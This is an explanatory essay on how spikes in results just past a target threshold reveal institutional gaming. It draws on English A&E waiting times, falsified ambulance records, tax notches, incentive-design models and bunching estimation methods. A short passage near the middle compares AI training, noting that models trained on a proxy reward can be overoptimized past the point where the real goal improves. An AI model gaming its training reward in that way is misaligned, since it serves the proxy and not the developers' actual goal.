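# Bunching at target thresholds as evidence of how institutions game their targets

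## What a spike at a target looks like and why it suggests gaming

Bunching at a target threshold is a pile-up of results just on the rewarded side of the threshold. A well-known case is hospital emergency departments in England, which have had a four-hour target since 2004. The clock starts when a patient arrives at accident and emergency (A&E) and stops when the patient leaves for a hospital bed, another service or home. According to Wyatt's *Waiting Times and Attendance Durations at English Accident and Emergency Departments* (2019), the government at first expected every patient to leave within four hours. Clinicians objected that some patients are better off staying longer under close observation, so the government lowered the required share to 98%, and in 2010 to 95%. The standard is still 95%, but the share was only 74.9% in 2025-26, and the interim aim is 85% by 2028-29, according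 to the National Audit Office's *Managing the flow of patients through hospital from A&E* (2026).

Managers have faced consequences for missing the target. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes how, in the early 2000s, the government published a yearly star rating for each NHS trust (a public body that runs hospitals or ambulance services), and managers with poor figures were more likely to be sacked.

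Wyatt sorted the A&E visits of 2015/16 by length and plotted the number in each half-hour as a bar, which gives a histogram. Few patients leave in the first half-hour. Many more leave at around two hours, and after that the bars get steadily shorter, as expected when most patients have simple problems and a minority have complicated ones. The number of departures then spikes in the half-hour that ends at minute 240. Just after minute 240, fewer patients leave than the downward slope would predict, and this trough is about as large as the spike.

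Illness and treatment don't change at minute 240, only the way the visit is counted. A visit of 239 minutes meets the target, while visits of 241 minutes and eleven hours count equally as failures. If a department simply got faster at everything, the whole histogram would slide to the left and stay smooth. A spike right next to the line means that cases near it are handled differently from the rest, and the most obvious explanation is the reward for meeting the target. Wyatt allows for several explanations but gives the most commonly cited one, which is that staff pick out patients who are about to go over four hours and hurry them along, but make no such effort for patients whose stay will be much shorter or much longer.

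### The basic terms

A *threshold reward* is one that people receive in full on one side of a cutoff and not at all on the other. The reward can be money, a good rating or the absence of trouble. A *continuous reward* changes a little with every small change in the measured result. NHS England proposed something closer to this in 2019, when it suggested judging departments by their average waiting time. *What does the NHS England review of waiting times mean*, by the health think tank the King's Fund, explains that every patient's wait affects an average, so a minute saved on a very long stay would count as much as a minute saved just before the fourth hour. (A pass mark for the average would create a new cutoff, this time for the whole department.) Continuous measures have weaknesses too, and an average can hide how much waits vary between patients. The King's Fund made up four departments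 with very different patterns of waits, all averaging 173 minutes.

*Bunching* means that more results fall just on the rewarded side of a cutoff than a smooth distribution would have there. Economists compare the actual results with the *counterfactual distribution*, which is how the results would be spread if the cutoff carried no reward. Analysts can't observe this distribution, so they estimate it, usually from the parts of the histogram well away from the cutoff. Their conclusions about the size of a spike depend on how good that estimate is.

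The surplus of cases on the rewarded side, relative to the counterfactual, is the *excess mass*. The shortage on the other side is the *missing mass*. Suppose a smooth curve would put 1,000 of a hospital's patients in the last half-hour before the cutoff and 800 in the half-hour after it, but the actual counts are 1,300 and 560. The excess mass is 300 and the missing mass in that next half-hour is 240. The other 60 patients may be people who would otherwise have stayed even longer, or people who would have left earlier but were delayed because staff were busy with somebody at three hours and fifty minutes. Bevan and Hood warn of this second kind of crowding, because a target puts pressure on those who fall short of it but also gives those who do better a reason to let their performance slide towards it.

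The pile is on whichever side of the target is rewarded. Short waits are good, so waits pile up just below their cutoff, with a trough just above it. High test scores and company earnings are good, so scores pile up at or just above the pass mark and earnings at or just above stock market analysts' forecasts, with a gap just below.

The four-hour target also has two cutoffs, one of 240 minutes for each patient and one of 95% of patients for each hospital. The spike in departures is at the 240-minute cutoff, but hospitals' results could also bunch at 95%. Bevan and Hood think English ambulance trusts did something similar. The trusts had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and their results suggested that they were trying to meet that figure without exceeding it.

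Most of this vocabulary comes from the study of taxes. A *notch* is a cutoff at which the reward jumps. *Buenas notches* (Slemrod, 2013) gives the example of an American tax credit for retirement saving. A married couple with an income of $30,000 could get back half of the first $2,000 they saved, or $1,000. With an income of $30,001 they got back a fifth, or $400, so one extra dollar of income could cost them $600. A *kink* is a cutoff at which only the rate of increase changes. Ordinary income tax brackets create kinks, because a person who earns a dollar more than the bracket limit pays the higher rate only on that dollar. For an individual patient, the four-hour mark is a notch. Notches and kinks also occur in many other places, such as quantity discounts and sales bonuses. *Bunching* (Kleven, 2016) notes that economists have extended the method from taxation to fields such as education,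 regulation and social insurance.

In the simplest theory, where everyone can choose their result exactly, a notch should leave an empty range just beyond it. A couple who save the full $2,000 would not choose to earn $30,100, because they would be better off with $30,000. Anagol, Davids and colleagues (2022) point out in *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions* that in real data some people do have incomes in that range, and that the pile-up at a kink is spread out rather than concentrated at the single point theory predicts. People cannot control their incomes to the dollar. Similarly, a nurse cannot create a free bed at minute 238, which is a good reason to expect a trough after four hours rather than an empty range.

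*Distortion* is any change in behaviour or records that the reward causes, whether harmful or useful. *Gaming* is the narrower term for raising the measured result in ways that do not serve the purpose of the measure. Gaming does not require a lie. Slemrod repeats a story that in Jerusalem, where the yearly property tax was higher per square metre for apartments of more than 120 square metres, some people bought two smaller apartments side by side and knocked down the wall between them. Every record in such a case is true, but the household has still defeated the point of the rule. A spike caused by the reward is therefore evidence of distortion, but whether it is also evidence of gaming depends on what people did to produce it.

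### Three readings of a spike

One possible explanation for a spike is that the records are false. For the eight-minute ambulance target, Bevan and Hood show that where nobody had tampered with the response times, the number of responses fell unevenly from one minute to the next, a pattern they call "noisy decline". Elsewhere there was a spike at eight minutes and too few responses between eight and nine. The health inspectorate of the time, the Commission for Health Improvement, found evidence in a third of ambulance trusts that times had been "corrected" to under eight minutes. Falsifying records is gaming on any definition. It also produces the most misleading kind of spike, because the histogram seems to show faster responses when no ambulance arrived any sooner.

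A spike may also reflect real changes that people made to meet the target, and these can help patients. If staff move a patient to a ward at minute 235 when she would otherwise have waited until minute 300, she spends about an hour less in a crowded department. The King's Fund credits the four-hour mark with creating urgency that gets patients into beds. But the same urgency can do harm if doctors with a few minutes left admit someone they could have sent home given time to arrange it. The King's Fund sees signs of this in the rise in admissions as the four-hour mark approaches.

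Other NHS targets produced real changes that were bad for patients. *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) gives examples, including a rule that family doctors should offer every patient an appointment within two working days. Many practices complied by refusing to book anything further ahead, and in one survey 30% of patients said their practice would not let them book three or more working days in advance. In Bristol, eye clinics met a target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. The waiting times reported for new patients may have been accurate, but at least 25 people are thought to have lost their sight because of the cancellations and delays.

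Finally, the spike may have a cause unrelated to the people being judged, since computers and recording habits often produce spikes. *Process Mining of Patient Flow in an Emergency Department* (2026) contains an extreme example, in which the recorded time from arrival to triage (the first sorting of patients by urgency) is exactly one second for all 1,754 cases. Nobody assesses a patient in one second, and the paper rightly treats the figure as a logging fault. Rounding can produce a less obvious artefact. If clerks rounded each length of stay to the nearest half-hour, there would be a spike at 240 minutes with or without a target. But there would also be spikes at 180 and 210, and the spike at 240 would include cases from both sides of the line. Details like these sometimes make it possible to tell an artefact from a response to the reward.

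A histogram is better evidence than the headline percentage. Bevan and Hood argue that when a trust reports that it has met its targets, the government cannot tell whether all is well, whether unmeasured services have suffered, whether staff have met the target in a way that defeats its purpose, or whether someone has falsified the figures. The histogram narrows these possibilities a little by showing that something happened close to the target. It cannot distinguish a patient moved at minute 235 from one moved at minute 250 but recorded at 235, because both add one case to the same bar.

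### The shape of gaming

The *shape* of gaming is which cases people distort, by how much, and how both change with the size of the reward. Describing it tells a reader much more than calling a hospital's figures "gamed". In the account that Wyatt reports, the distortion at four hours is narrow. It affects patients who are about to pass the four-hour limit, but not those who will leave in ninety minutes or stay all night. The size of the distortion is the number of minutes by which staff shorten each affected stay or falsify its length. If the penalty for missing the target grew, staff might distort the same patients' stays by more, or they might start to distort the stays of patients further from the limit. A single count of excess cases might not distinguish these two responses.

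The shape of the reward determines where to look for gaming. When the reward depends on reaching a threshold, most of the gain from a little extra effort or dishonesty lies close to the cutoff. A continuous reward offers some gain at every level of performance, so gaming could be spread thinly over all cases and leave the histogram smooth.

Developers of AI models mostly use continuous rewards. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a model produces many answers, a program scores each one, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score is a *proxy reward*, a measurable stand-in for the designer's actual goal, such as helpful answers. Hospital targets are proxies too. *Beyond Targets*, a commentary on New Zealand's six-hour emergency target, notes that the target's aim is to prevent inappropriately long waits, not to give everyone a six-hour wait. But a training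 score usually has no cutoff where answers would pile up, because a slightly higher score earns slightly more reward. The typical worry is instead *overoptimization*, which means training or selecting on the proxy past the point at which the true goal stops improving. The *pass/fail reward*, which is one if an answer passes a check and zero if it does not, is an exception because it has a cutoff.

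### The order of work

An analyst using a spike as evidence should predict what pattern the reward would produce before looking at the data, because almost any lump in a histogram can seem to confirm a suspicion afterwards. The next step is to measure the excess and missing mass and see how much they depend on the counterfactual. The analyst then has to check the records, preferably against a source the institution does not control, to find out whether staff changed the care or only the paperwork.

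Gaming can also leave a histogram smooth. A school can focus on the pupils near the pass mark and neglect the others without producing a visible spike in the scores, so the analyst also has to look for distortion that bunching cannot reveal. Where there is a spike, the analyst still has to rule out rounding, software and other causes unrelated to the reward. The most direct test is to change the reward, by moving the cutoff, abolishing it or having somebody else record the results, and see whether the spike moves or disappears. Comparisons with the training of AI models should wait until then, since a spike caused by a recording fault is not evidence of how institutions or models game their targets.

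## Predicting the distortion from the form of the reward

To predict the pattern that a reward will produce, an analyst needs a model of what people gain and lose by changing a result. A very simple one is enough to start with. Each person or institution, which economists call an *agent*, has a result that it would get without the reward. The agent can move that result by d units at a cost of d²/2, so each further unit costs more than the last. Moving the result one unit costs 0.5, and moving it ten units costs 50. This is a reasonable guess for most kinds of effort, since people try the easy methods first, and for many kinds of dishonesty, since large alterations are easier to spot.

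The model covers both real changes and false records, so the distortion it predicts may or may not be gaming. Higher results are better here, as with test scores.

### One model and two rewards

Suppose agents receive a reward of B if their result reaches a cutoff T, and lose d²/2 by moving their result d units. Agents already at or above T gain nothing by moving. An agent d units below T gains by moving up to it if d is less than √(2B). Nobody moves past T, because the extra units increase the loss without increasing the reward. So agents less than √(2B) below T move exactly to T, and the rest stay where they are.

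Now suppose that agents receive a continuous reward of b for each unit instead. Moving by d earns bd and costs d²/2. The marginal cost is d, so every agent moves until d equals b, wherever they start.

Suppose 100 agents have results spread evenly from 0 to 100, the cutoff is 60, and the reward is either B = 50 or b = 0.5.

| | Threshold reward, B = 50 | Continuous reward, b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
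| Who moves | the 10 agents between 50 and 60 | all 100 agents |
| Total movement | 50 units | 50 units |
| Total cost to the agents | about 167 | 12.5 |
| Rewards paid out | 2,500 | 2,525 |
| Mark on the histogram | spike at 60, gap from 50 to 60 | none |

The two rewards produce the same total movement for almost the same money, but the threshold reward costs the agents about thirteen times as much. The agent who starts at 50 has to move ten units, at a cost of 50, which uses up the entire reward. Under the continuous reward, each agent moves only half a unit, at a cost of 0.125. This difference depends on the cost rising with the square of the distance moved. If every unit cost the same, 50 units would cost the same however the agents divided them up.

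The continuous reward moves the whole histogram half a unit to the right without changing its shape. To find the shift, an analyst would need results from before the reward began, or from similar agents who were never offered it.

A larger reward also has different effects under threshold and continuous schemes. If the threshold reward B rises from 50 to 200, the reach doubles from ten units to twenty, so agents who start further away now move to the threshold. Existing distortions stay the same size, and the agent who starts at 55 still moves five units. Under a continuous reward everyone was already moving, so a larger reward makes everyone move further.

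A continuous reward that stops at a cap produces a mixture of the two patterns. Suppose agents earn 5 per unit up to a result of 60 and nothing for units above that. Those below 55 move up by five, those between 55 and 60 stop at 60, and those above 60 do not move. This produces a spike of five agents at the cap but no gap beside it. The cap is a kink because only the rate of reward changes there.

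In *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, Kleven and Waseem (2012) apply a richer model of the same kind to income tax in Pakistan, where the tax bill jumped at certain incomes. In the model, everyone whose income would otherwise be slightly above a cutoff moves down to it. The last to move is the person who is indifferent between the cutoff and the best income above it. Kleven and Waseem found large spikes in the tax records, although they estimate that earnings respond only weakly to tax rates. A jump in the tax bill is a strong enough incentive that even reluctant people respond. So a large spike may show only that the reward was large, not that the same people readily distort their results whenever they are paid to.

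The prediction of a gap was much less accurate. About 90% of wage earners stayed in a range just above the cutoffs where they could have had more money and more leisure by earning less. Kleven and Waseem think many of them misunderstood the tax or had not noticed it.

### When agents cannot control the result exactly

The model so far assumes that agents can choose their result exactly. Grant, in *The Essential Economics of Threshold-Based Incentives*, drops that assumption. In his model an agent aims at a result x and gets x plus a random error, which follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with standard deviation σ. One more unit of effort then raises the expected reward by

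(B/σ) φ((T − x)/σ),

where φ is the standard normal density, meaning the height of the bell curve at that point. With B = 50 and σ = 5, another unit is worth about 4.0 to an agent who is aiming exactly at the cutoff. Ten units away it is worth 0.54, and twenty units away 0.001. Nearly all of the incentive is close to the line, but it now exists on both sides of it.

Each agent adds effort until the cost of a little more equals this value. Agents who would otherwise fall four units short try hardest, moving about four units, which takes them to the cutoff and gives them an even chance of passing. Agents ten units short move only 0.7 units. Agents who start at the cutoff move 3.2 units, and even those five units above it move about 1.6, because they might be unlucky. Grant calls this precautionary effort.

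Total movement in the example is still 50 units, but only about three more agents pass, compared with ten under exact control. The histogram has no spike at the cutoff of 60, where its height is the same as it would have been without the reward. It rises to about 24% above its counterfactual height at around 67 and falls to about 24% below it at around 53. Chance variation would hide this pattern with 100 agents, but an analyst with data on many thousands might see a gentle wave.

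A common way to test for bunching is to look for a sudden jump at the cutoff, but Grant points out that random error generally removes the jump even when the incentive is strong. He prefers to compare each agent's result with a measure of prior ability, as he does for runners trying to finish a hundred-mile race in under 24 hours.

By the same reasoning, if a spike is sharp, like the one at four hours in English emergency departments, somebody must have been able to control the result to within a few minutes, whether by moving the patient or by editing the record.

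As the error grows, a threshold reward becomes more like a continuous one. With σ = 50, another unit of effort is worth 0.40 at the cutoff, 0.39 ten units away and 0.24 fifty units away. Everyone has a weak incentive to do a little better, so there is almost no bunching at the cutoff.

Research on teachers' incentives describes both how effort concentrates near a target and how noise weakens that concentration. Macartney, McMillan and Petronijevic (2021), in *A Quantitative Framework for Analyzing the Distributional Effects of Incentive Schemes*, estimate from school records that effort rises and then falls. The model in *Achievement Effects of Individual Performance Incentives in a Teacher Merit Pay Tournament* predicts that teachers who come close to an award one year will try harder the next, but not if the scores are too noisy.

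Agents can miss the exact point for reasons other than random error. In the model of Anagol and colleagues, people know what they will earn but have only a few options, such as possible jobs or contracts, and they take the best one available. A notch still produces a sudden drop at the cutoff, but the surplus on the rewarded side is spread out, and the other side has fewer people than usual, though not zero. A blurred spike with a sudden drop at the cutoff therefore suggests limited options, and one without that drop suggests that agents could not be sure which side they would end up on.

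Anagol and colleagues also found that South African taxpayers behaved at the lowest tax kink as if it were a notch. Some may have wanted to avoid the hassle of paying any tax, or wrongly believed that the higher rate applied to their whole income. A prediction has to start from the reward as people perceive it, which can differ substantially from the official rules.

Computer scientists have a similar problem when they model how people adapt to an automated pass/fail decision. The standard model assumes that everyone is fully informed and responds strategically, so a tiny change in the rule can make overall behaviour jump. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) proposes models in which some people are uninformed or don't respond strategically, and requires that small changes in the rule produce smooth changes in overall behaviour.

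### Fixed costs, movable cutoffs and second thresholds

Falsifying a record usually has a fixed cost, because somebody has to get into the system and risk their job however small the alteration. With exact control and a fixed cost of 32 added to the usual d²/2, six agents still move under the threshold reward, instead of ten. Under the continuous reward, no agent could gain more than 0.125 by moving, so even a fixed cost of 0.2 stops everybody. Fixed costs are therefore a much better defence against small gains spread over many cases than against a large gain at a threshold. The defence fails if one person can alter all hundred records at once and incur the fixed cost only once.

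Agents may also have a choice between improving and cheating. Suppose that improving by d units costs d²/2, while falsifying a result costs a fixed 24 plus 1 for each unit of exaggeration. Under the threshold reward, agents within eight units of the cutoff find it cheaper to improve, those between eight and 26 units away find it cheaper to cheat, and those further away do neither. The spike at 60 then contains eight improvements and eighteen false records. With a lower fixed cost, cheating would begin closer to the cutoff. Under the continuous reward of 0.5 per unit, nobody cheats, because each unit of exaggeration costs 1.

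Sometimes agents can move the cutoff. A company might persuade analysts to lower their forecast, or a manager might negotiate an easier target. If the 100 agents get the cutoff lowered from 60 to 50, they gain 500 in total. The spike moves to 50 and the gap now runs from 40 to 50, so the histogram looks the same as before relative to the cutoff. To detect this, a researcher would have to examine how the cutoff was set.

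A continuous reward doesn't necessarily solve this problem. If it pays 0.5 for each unit above an agreed baseline and deducts 0.5 for each unit below, lowering the baseline by ten is also worth 500 to the agents. They would haggle just as hard over the baseline, although this would not change how far anyone moved.

A second threshold, such as the rule that 95% of patients must leave within four hours, changes which results are worth moving. Suppose a manager controls 100 results and receives a reward of 100 if enough of them reach 60. Forty reach it without help. If she needs 45, she moves the five nearest results up to 60, at a cost of about 21, and stops. If she needs 48, she moves eight, because the cost of about 85 is still less than the reward. If she needs 49, the cost would be about 121, so she moves none.

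The size of the spike at 60 therefore depends on how far the institution is from its other target, the required share. Hospitals that are a little short of it should have the largest spikes, and hospitals that are comfortably above it or too far below to reach it should have none. A histogram that pools all of them would blur these differences. In the model, managers also have no reason to exceed the required share, which fits the English ambulance trusts that seemed to aim for 75% and no more. The model can also help test what staff are responding to. Only about three-quarters of patients in England now leave within four hours, so if the 95% rule were all that mattered, most departments would have little reason to hurry a patient at minute 235. If a spike persisted just before four hours, it would point to some other pressure, such as a lower interim target or staff getting into trouble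 over each breach.

### Why linear pay removes games with timing

Economists did not always regard cutoffs as a problem. James Mirrlees showed that, in a simple model, an employer could get almost ideal results from a very lenient cutoff with a very harsh punishment for falling below it. *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (Holmström, 2016) explains that if results follow a normal distribution, an extremely bad one is overwhelming evidence of low effort. Workers who try hard will almost never be punished, and the threat keeps them trying.

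Holmström calls this solution unrealistic. It works because the worker chooses once, at the start, how hard to work and can't react to later events, but real workers can see how they are doing. His example is a salesperson who gets a bonus for reaching a monthly target. She may push sales into the next month to get a head start if the month is nearly over and she is far short, or if she has already reached the target.

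Using the numbers above, suppose she gets 50 for selling at least 60 units in a month, and would normally sell 55 in March and 65 in April. She earns one bonus. If she can bring five of the April sales forward, she sells 60 in each month and earns two. The company sells 120 units either way. If she instead received a commission of 0.5 per unit, she would earn 60 in total whichever month the sales fell in, so she would have no reason to move them.

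Holmström and Milgrom (1987) proved this intuition in *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*. In the version that Holmström describes, the agent makes one sale or none in each period, knows the full history of earlier sales, and decides each time how hard to try. The agent dislikes risk to the same degree however rich she becomes, and her effort has a cost in money. Under these conditions, the best scheme for the employer is a base payment plus the same bonus for every sale. Total pay is then *linear*, meaning that it forms a straight line when plotted against total sales, and the dates of the sales don't affect it. The agent then does best by putting in the same effort in every period. The result also holds when time is continuous and the agent controls the average rate at which a randomly fluctuating total grows.

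The paper attributes the result partly to the agent's many available strategies, which allow her to "undermine and exploit" complicated pay rules. A linear pay rule gives her nothing to exploit, because the next sale pays the same amount whatever has happened so far.

The proof needs strong assumptions, but Holmström lists several later papers that derive linear pay in other ways. One of them, by Gabriel Carroll, looks for the scheme with the best guaranteed minimum outcome for an employer who knows very little about what the agent can do. A more practical limit is that the commission rate also has to stay the same over time. If it is going to rise in January, a salesperson has good reason to delay her December sales.

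### What linear pay leaves in place

A salesperson on commission may stop shifting sales between months and still neglect her customers. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study jobs with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. They keep the linear scheme of their earlier paper, so cutoffs can't cause any distortion they find. One of their examples is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to drill basic skills at the expense of curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

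Suppose a teacher will happily work 40 hours a week for a fixed salary and doesn't mind how she divides the time. The school asks for 20 hours on tested skills and 20 on everything else. Suppose also that the value of her work is the product of the two numbers, 400, so that neither kind of teaching is worth much without the other. Now the school adds a small bonus for test scores. An hour on tested skills earns something extra and an hour on anything else does not, so she moves all her time to the tested skills. She may even work 45 hours, but the value of her work falls to zero because she spends no time on anything else.

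Holmström and Milgrom prove a general version of this. If nobody can measure an essential task, and the burden on the worker depends only on the total time she spends working, then the best linear pay scheme is a fixed wage with no bonus, even if she doesn't mind risk. They assume that people will do a fair amount of work without a bonus, which seems right for most teachers but would be wrong for some jobs.

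When the tasks compete less directly, some bonus can be worthwhile. If test scores measure the tested skills without error, the best bonus per unit of tested teaching is

value of the tested unit − (value of an untested unit × untested units displaced).

Suppose a unit of tested teaching is worth 1, and each extra unit displaces 0.6 units of untested teaching worth 1.5 each. The best bonus per unit of tested teaching is then 1 − (0.6 × 1.5), or 0.1. An employer who considered only the tested task would pay ten times as much. If doing more of one kind of teaching made the other easier, the best bonus would be above 1.

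Linear pay also gives agents a reason to falsify results. Holmström treats manipulation as a second task, one that raises the measured result but is worth nothing to the employer. In the cost model, suppose an agent can raise the result by real work or by manipulation, and that d units of either cost d²/2. At a rate of b per unit, the agent does b units of each. The real work is worth b, and the two activities together cost b². At b = 1, which would be the best rate if manipulation were impossible, the costs equal the benefit. The best rate is 0.5, and even then half of the measured improvement is false. At that rate, the histogram shifts by one unit, without a spike that would reveal the manipulation.

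Holmström's real example is Wells Fargo, an American bank that rewarded branch managers for selling customers more products. Some managers opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. These accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million but cost it $185 million in penalties and seriously damaged its reputation. The managers had sales goals, so cutoffs may have added to the pressure. But a plain commission on each new account would also have rewarded them for opening empty accounts.

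Detecting neglect of work that a target leaves out requires measuring that work for a purpose other than pay. Andrabi and Brown (2022) did this in *Subjective versus Objective Incentives and Teacher Productivity*, which compared teachers rewarded for test scores with teachers rewarded on a subjective assessment. The test-based reward worsened student outcomes other than test scores, and teaching quality fell. Teachers' attendance rose under the subjective reward. They attribute most of the difference to how noisy each reward was and how far it drew teachers away from the rest of their work.

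## Measuring the spike

An analyst who has predicted where a reward should produce a surplus and a shortage usually measures them with the *bunching estimator*. The analyst fits a smooth curve to the parts of the histogram that the cutoff should not have affected, continues the curve across the part near the cutoff, and measures how far the actual bars are above or below it. Raj Chetty and three colleagues introduced the method in a 2011 study of Danish income tax, building on work by Emmanuel Saez. Kleven and Waseem (2013) extended it to notches in *Using notches to uncover optimization frictions and structural elasticities*.

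*Ready, Set, Bunch!*, a World Bank guide for beginners, sets out the assumptions behind this method. People must move across the cutoff in only one direction, and only from nearby. Without the reward, the distribution would also have to be regular enough for an analyst to reconstruct its middle from its outer parts. The guide notes that this last assumption may be a strong one.

### The standard procedure

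The analyst first sorts the results into bins of equal width. Narrow bins show exactly where the counts change, but each holds few cases, so the counts vary a lot by chance. Wide bins give steadier counts but can hide a sudden change. At a notch, the cutoff has to be on the boundary between two bins, because a bin that straddled it would combine the surplus on one side with the shortage on the other. Each bin should also contain the same number of round figures. Every ten-minute bin contains two multiples of five, but some seven-minute bins contain one and others two, which would create bumps if clerks tend to round to multiples of five.

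The next step, before fitting anything, is to plot the bins and mark the window of results that the cutoff may have affected. Waseem, in *Essays on taxation in limited tax capacity environment*, sets the near edge of the window by eye, because the surplus at a notch is usually sharp enough to leave little doubt about where it begins. The shortage on the other side fades out gradually, so the far edge has to be set by a rule later in the procedure.

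The analyst then fits a polynomial, which is a curve made from powers of the measured result:

count in bin j = β₀ + β₁z_j + β₂z_j² + … + β_p z_jᵖ + γ_j + error

Here z_j is the position of bin j, and p is the degree of the polynomial. γ_j is a separate adjustment for each bin inside the window, and is zero everywhere else. Because each bin in the window has its own adjustment, the counts there don't affect the curve. The β terms give the counterfactual distribution, and each γ is the surplus or shortage in one bin. The excess mass is the sum of the γs on the rewarded side, and the missing mass is the sum on the other side with the sign reversed.

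A polynomial is convenient because it can fit many shapes without a theory of why results are distributed as they are. If its degree is too low, it misses real bends in the data, and if the degree is too high, it fits noise outside the window and can swing up or down inside it, where no data constrain it. In their 2012 draft, Kleven and Waseem chose the window and the degree so that the counterfactual "looks credible", then varied both to see whether the results changed. A statistical criterion that penalises extra terms can make the choice of degree less subjective. Marx (2024), in *Dynamic Bunching Estimation with Panel Data*, used a third-degree polynomial and $1,000 bins for the incomes of American charities, and excluded incomes from $80,000 to $130,000.

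To find the far edge, the analyst first places it very close to the cutoff, where the missing mass is much smaller than the excess mass. She then moves it outwards in small steps, refitting the curve each time, until the two masses are equal. They should be equal because every extra case on the rewarded side must have come from the other side. The rule fails if the cutoff also makes cases disappear from the data. Marx finds that some charities near a reporting cutoff apparently stop filing their returns or file them late, which adds to the missing mass above the cutoff but not to the excess mass below it.

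Kinks need a different rule, because the lower rate of reward also changes the results of people who stay beyond the cutoff. Chetty and his colleagues raised the curve on that side by a constant proportion until the total number of cases under it matched the number observed.

The last step is to estimate the error with a *bootstrap*. The analyst randomly samples the differences between the actual counts and the fitted values, adds the sampled differences to the fitted values to make an artificial histogram, and repeats the whole procedure on it. After many repetitions, the standard deviation of the estimates serves as the standard error. Many bunching studies have so many cases that ordinary sampling error is tiny, and the World Bank guide suggests that this method also captures some of the error from using the wrong curve. But it can capture only the misfit outside the window, because inside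 the window the analyst has no undisturbed counts to compare with the curve.

### An invented histogram

Suppose an emergency department has a four-hour target and about 100 patients leave in every ten-minute period far from the cutoff. The fitted curve is then flat at 100.

| Length of stay (minutes) | Actual | Counterfactual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 211–220 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 221–230 | 150 | 100 | +50 |
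| 231–240 | 190 | 100 | +90 |
| 241–250 | 40 | 100 | −60 |
| 251–260 | 60 | 100 | −40 |
| 261–270 | 75 | 100 | −25 |
| 271–280 | 85 | 100 | −15 |
| 281–290 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The excess mass is 50 + 90, or 140. With the far edge of the window at 250 minutes, the missing mass is 60. It rises to 100 at 260 minutes, 125 at 270 and 140 at 280, where it equals the excess mass and the search stops.

Whether an excess of 140 patients is large depends on how busy the department is, so economists divide the excess by the height of the counterfactual. Here the result is 1.4 bins, or 14 minutes of waiting. In the simplest model, where everyone within a certain distance of the cutoff moves to it, the department would have hurried every patient who was going to stay between 240 and 254 minutes, and nobody else.

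The table shows that this isn't literally what happened, because 40 patients still left between 241 and 250 minutes, and some of those who moved would have stayed beyond 270. The average time saved was also larger than 14 minutes. If the patients in each bin are at its midpoint on average, the department cut about 3,250 minutes from its total, or 23 minutes for each of the 140 patients. The department may have shortened these stays or only recorded them as shorter.

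### Simpler tests for a jump

A simpler test is enough to show whether the histogram has a break at the cutoff. It compares each bin with the average of its two neighbours. In a smooth distribution, the two should be about equal. The accounting researchers David Burgstahler and Ilia Dichev used this test in a 1997 study of company earnings whose interpretation is still disputed. In the invented histogram, the last bin before the cutoff holds 190 patients, and its neighbours hold 150 and 40, an average of 95. The standard error of the difference is about √(190 + (150 + 40)/4), or 15.4, so the surplus of 95 is roughly six standard errors.

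This test needs no polynomial or window and can be done by hand. But it can miss a surplus spread over several bins. The bin from 221 to 230 minutes has a surplus of 50 patients, but its count of 150 looks normal because its neighbours average 145. The test can also give a false positive where a distribution has a natural peak. If three neighbouring bins hold 8,000, 10,000 and 8,000 cases, the middle one exceeds the average of the other two by 17 standard errors, even if nobody manipulated anything.

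The economist Justin McCrary published a more formal test in 2008. He designed it for studies that estimate the effect of passing a cutoff, such as an exam pass mark, by comparing people just above and just below it. The comparison is misleading if people can choose which side they fall on. McCrary makes a very fine histogram, smooths it separately on each side with short straight lines, and compares the two smoothed heights at the cutoff. The measure is the difference between their logarithms, which is zero if there is no jump. With the nearest bins as a rough substitute for the smoothed heights, the difference in the invented example is ln(190/40), or about 1.56.

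Matias Cattaneo, Michael Jansson and Xinwei Ma removed the histogram from this procedure in 2020. They start from the share of cases at or below each value. The slope of this cumulative share is the density, so they fit a polynomial to the cumulative share near the cutoff and compare the slopes on the two sides. The analyst no longer has to choose a bin width, but still has to choose how wide a range to smooth over. The method corrects its standard errors for the bias that smoothing introduces.

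Both density tests can detect a sharp jump without assumptions about the distribution far from the threshold, but neither estimates how many cases moved. If staff move equal numbers of cases up and down across the threshold, the density can be the same height on both sides, and the tests will find nothing. They can also miss a large pile-up at a kink. Anagol and colleagues show that when people have only a limited number of options, bunching at a kink is tent-shaped, peaking at the cutoff with similar slopes on both sides, so the histogram has a hump but no jump. A jump can also have an innocent cause. If clerks round times to the nearest five minutes, cases will pile up at exactly 240 minutes, which meets a four-hour target, and a test designed for continuous measurements may flag this as manipulation.

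### Why the size of a spike does not reveal responsiveness

Tax economists usually want to estimate the *elasticity* as well as count the people who moved. The elasticity is the percentage by which income falls when the share of each extra dollar that people keep after tax falls by 1%. Someone studying a hospital target would similarly want to know how far staff are willing to go to meet it, since that would help predict the effect of a larger penalty.

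Blomquist, Newey and colleagues (2017) prove in *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity* that the size of a spike cannot by itself show how strongly people respond. A spike may also be large because many people would have had results near the cutoff anyway. Suppose a kink produces a spike of 140 cases. If there would otherwise have been 100 cases per ten minutes near the cutoff, people moved their results by up to 14 minutes. If there would have been 200, they moved them by up to 7 minutes, and if 50, by up to 28. Nobody can observe which number is right, because the people who would have been in that range are now in the spike.

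At a kink, even the full histogram of incomes cannot identify the elasticity. Blomquist and colleagues prove that for any positive elasticity, some smooth distribution of preferences reproduces the observed incomes exactly. In their illustration, elasticities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 all produce the same income distribution. The lower the elasticity, the more people must have preferences that put them near the kink. Small spikes have the same problem. Saez gets an estimate by assuming that the density is a straight line across the kink, and Chetty by assuming that it is a polynomial. Either assumption may be reasonable, but the data inside the window cannot confirm it.

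This objection is serious for precise estimates of responsiveness, but weaker when a spike is used only as evidence that the reward changed something. Goff (2022), in *Partial Identification from Bunching at Kinks and Notches*, points out that bunching is still compelling evidence of some response if the distribution would otherwise have been smooth. For counts of moved cases, the seriousness of the objection falls between these two. If every extra case is at exactly 240 minutes, an analyst can count them almost directly. If they are spread over twenty minutes, as in the invented example, the count depends on the height of the curve.

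### Ways to narrow the answer

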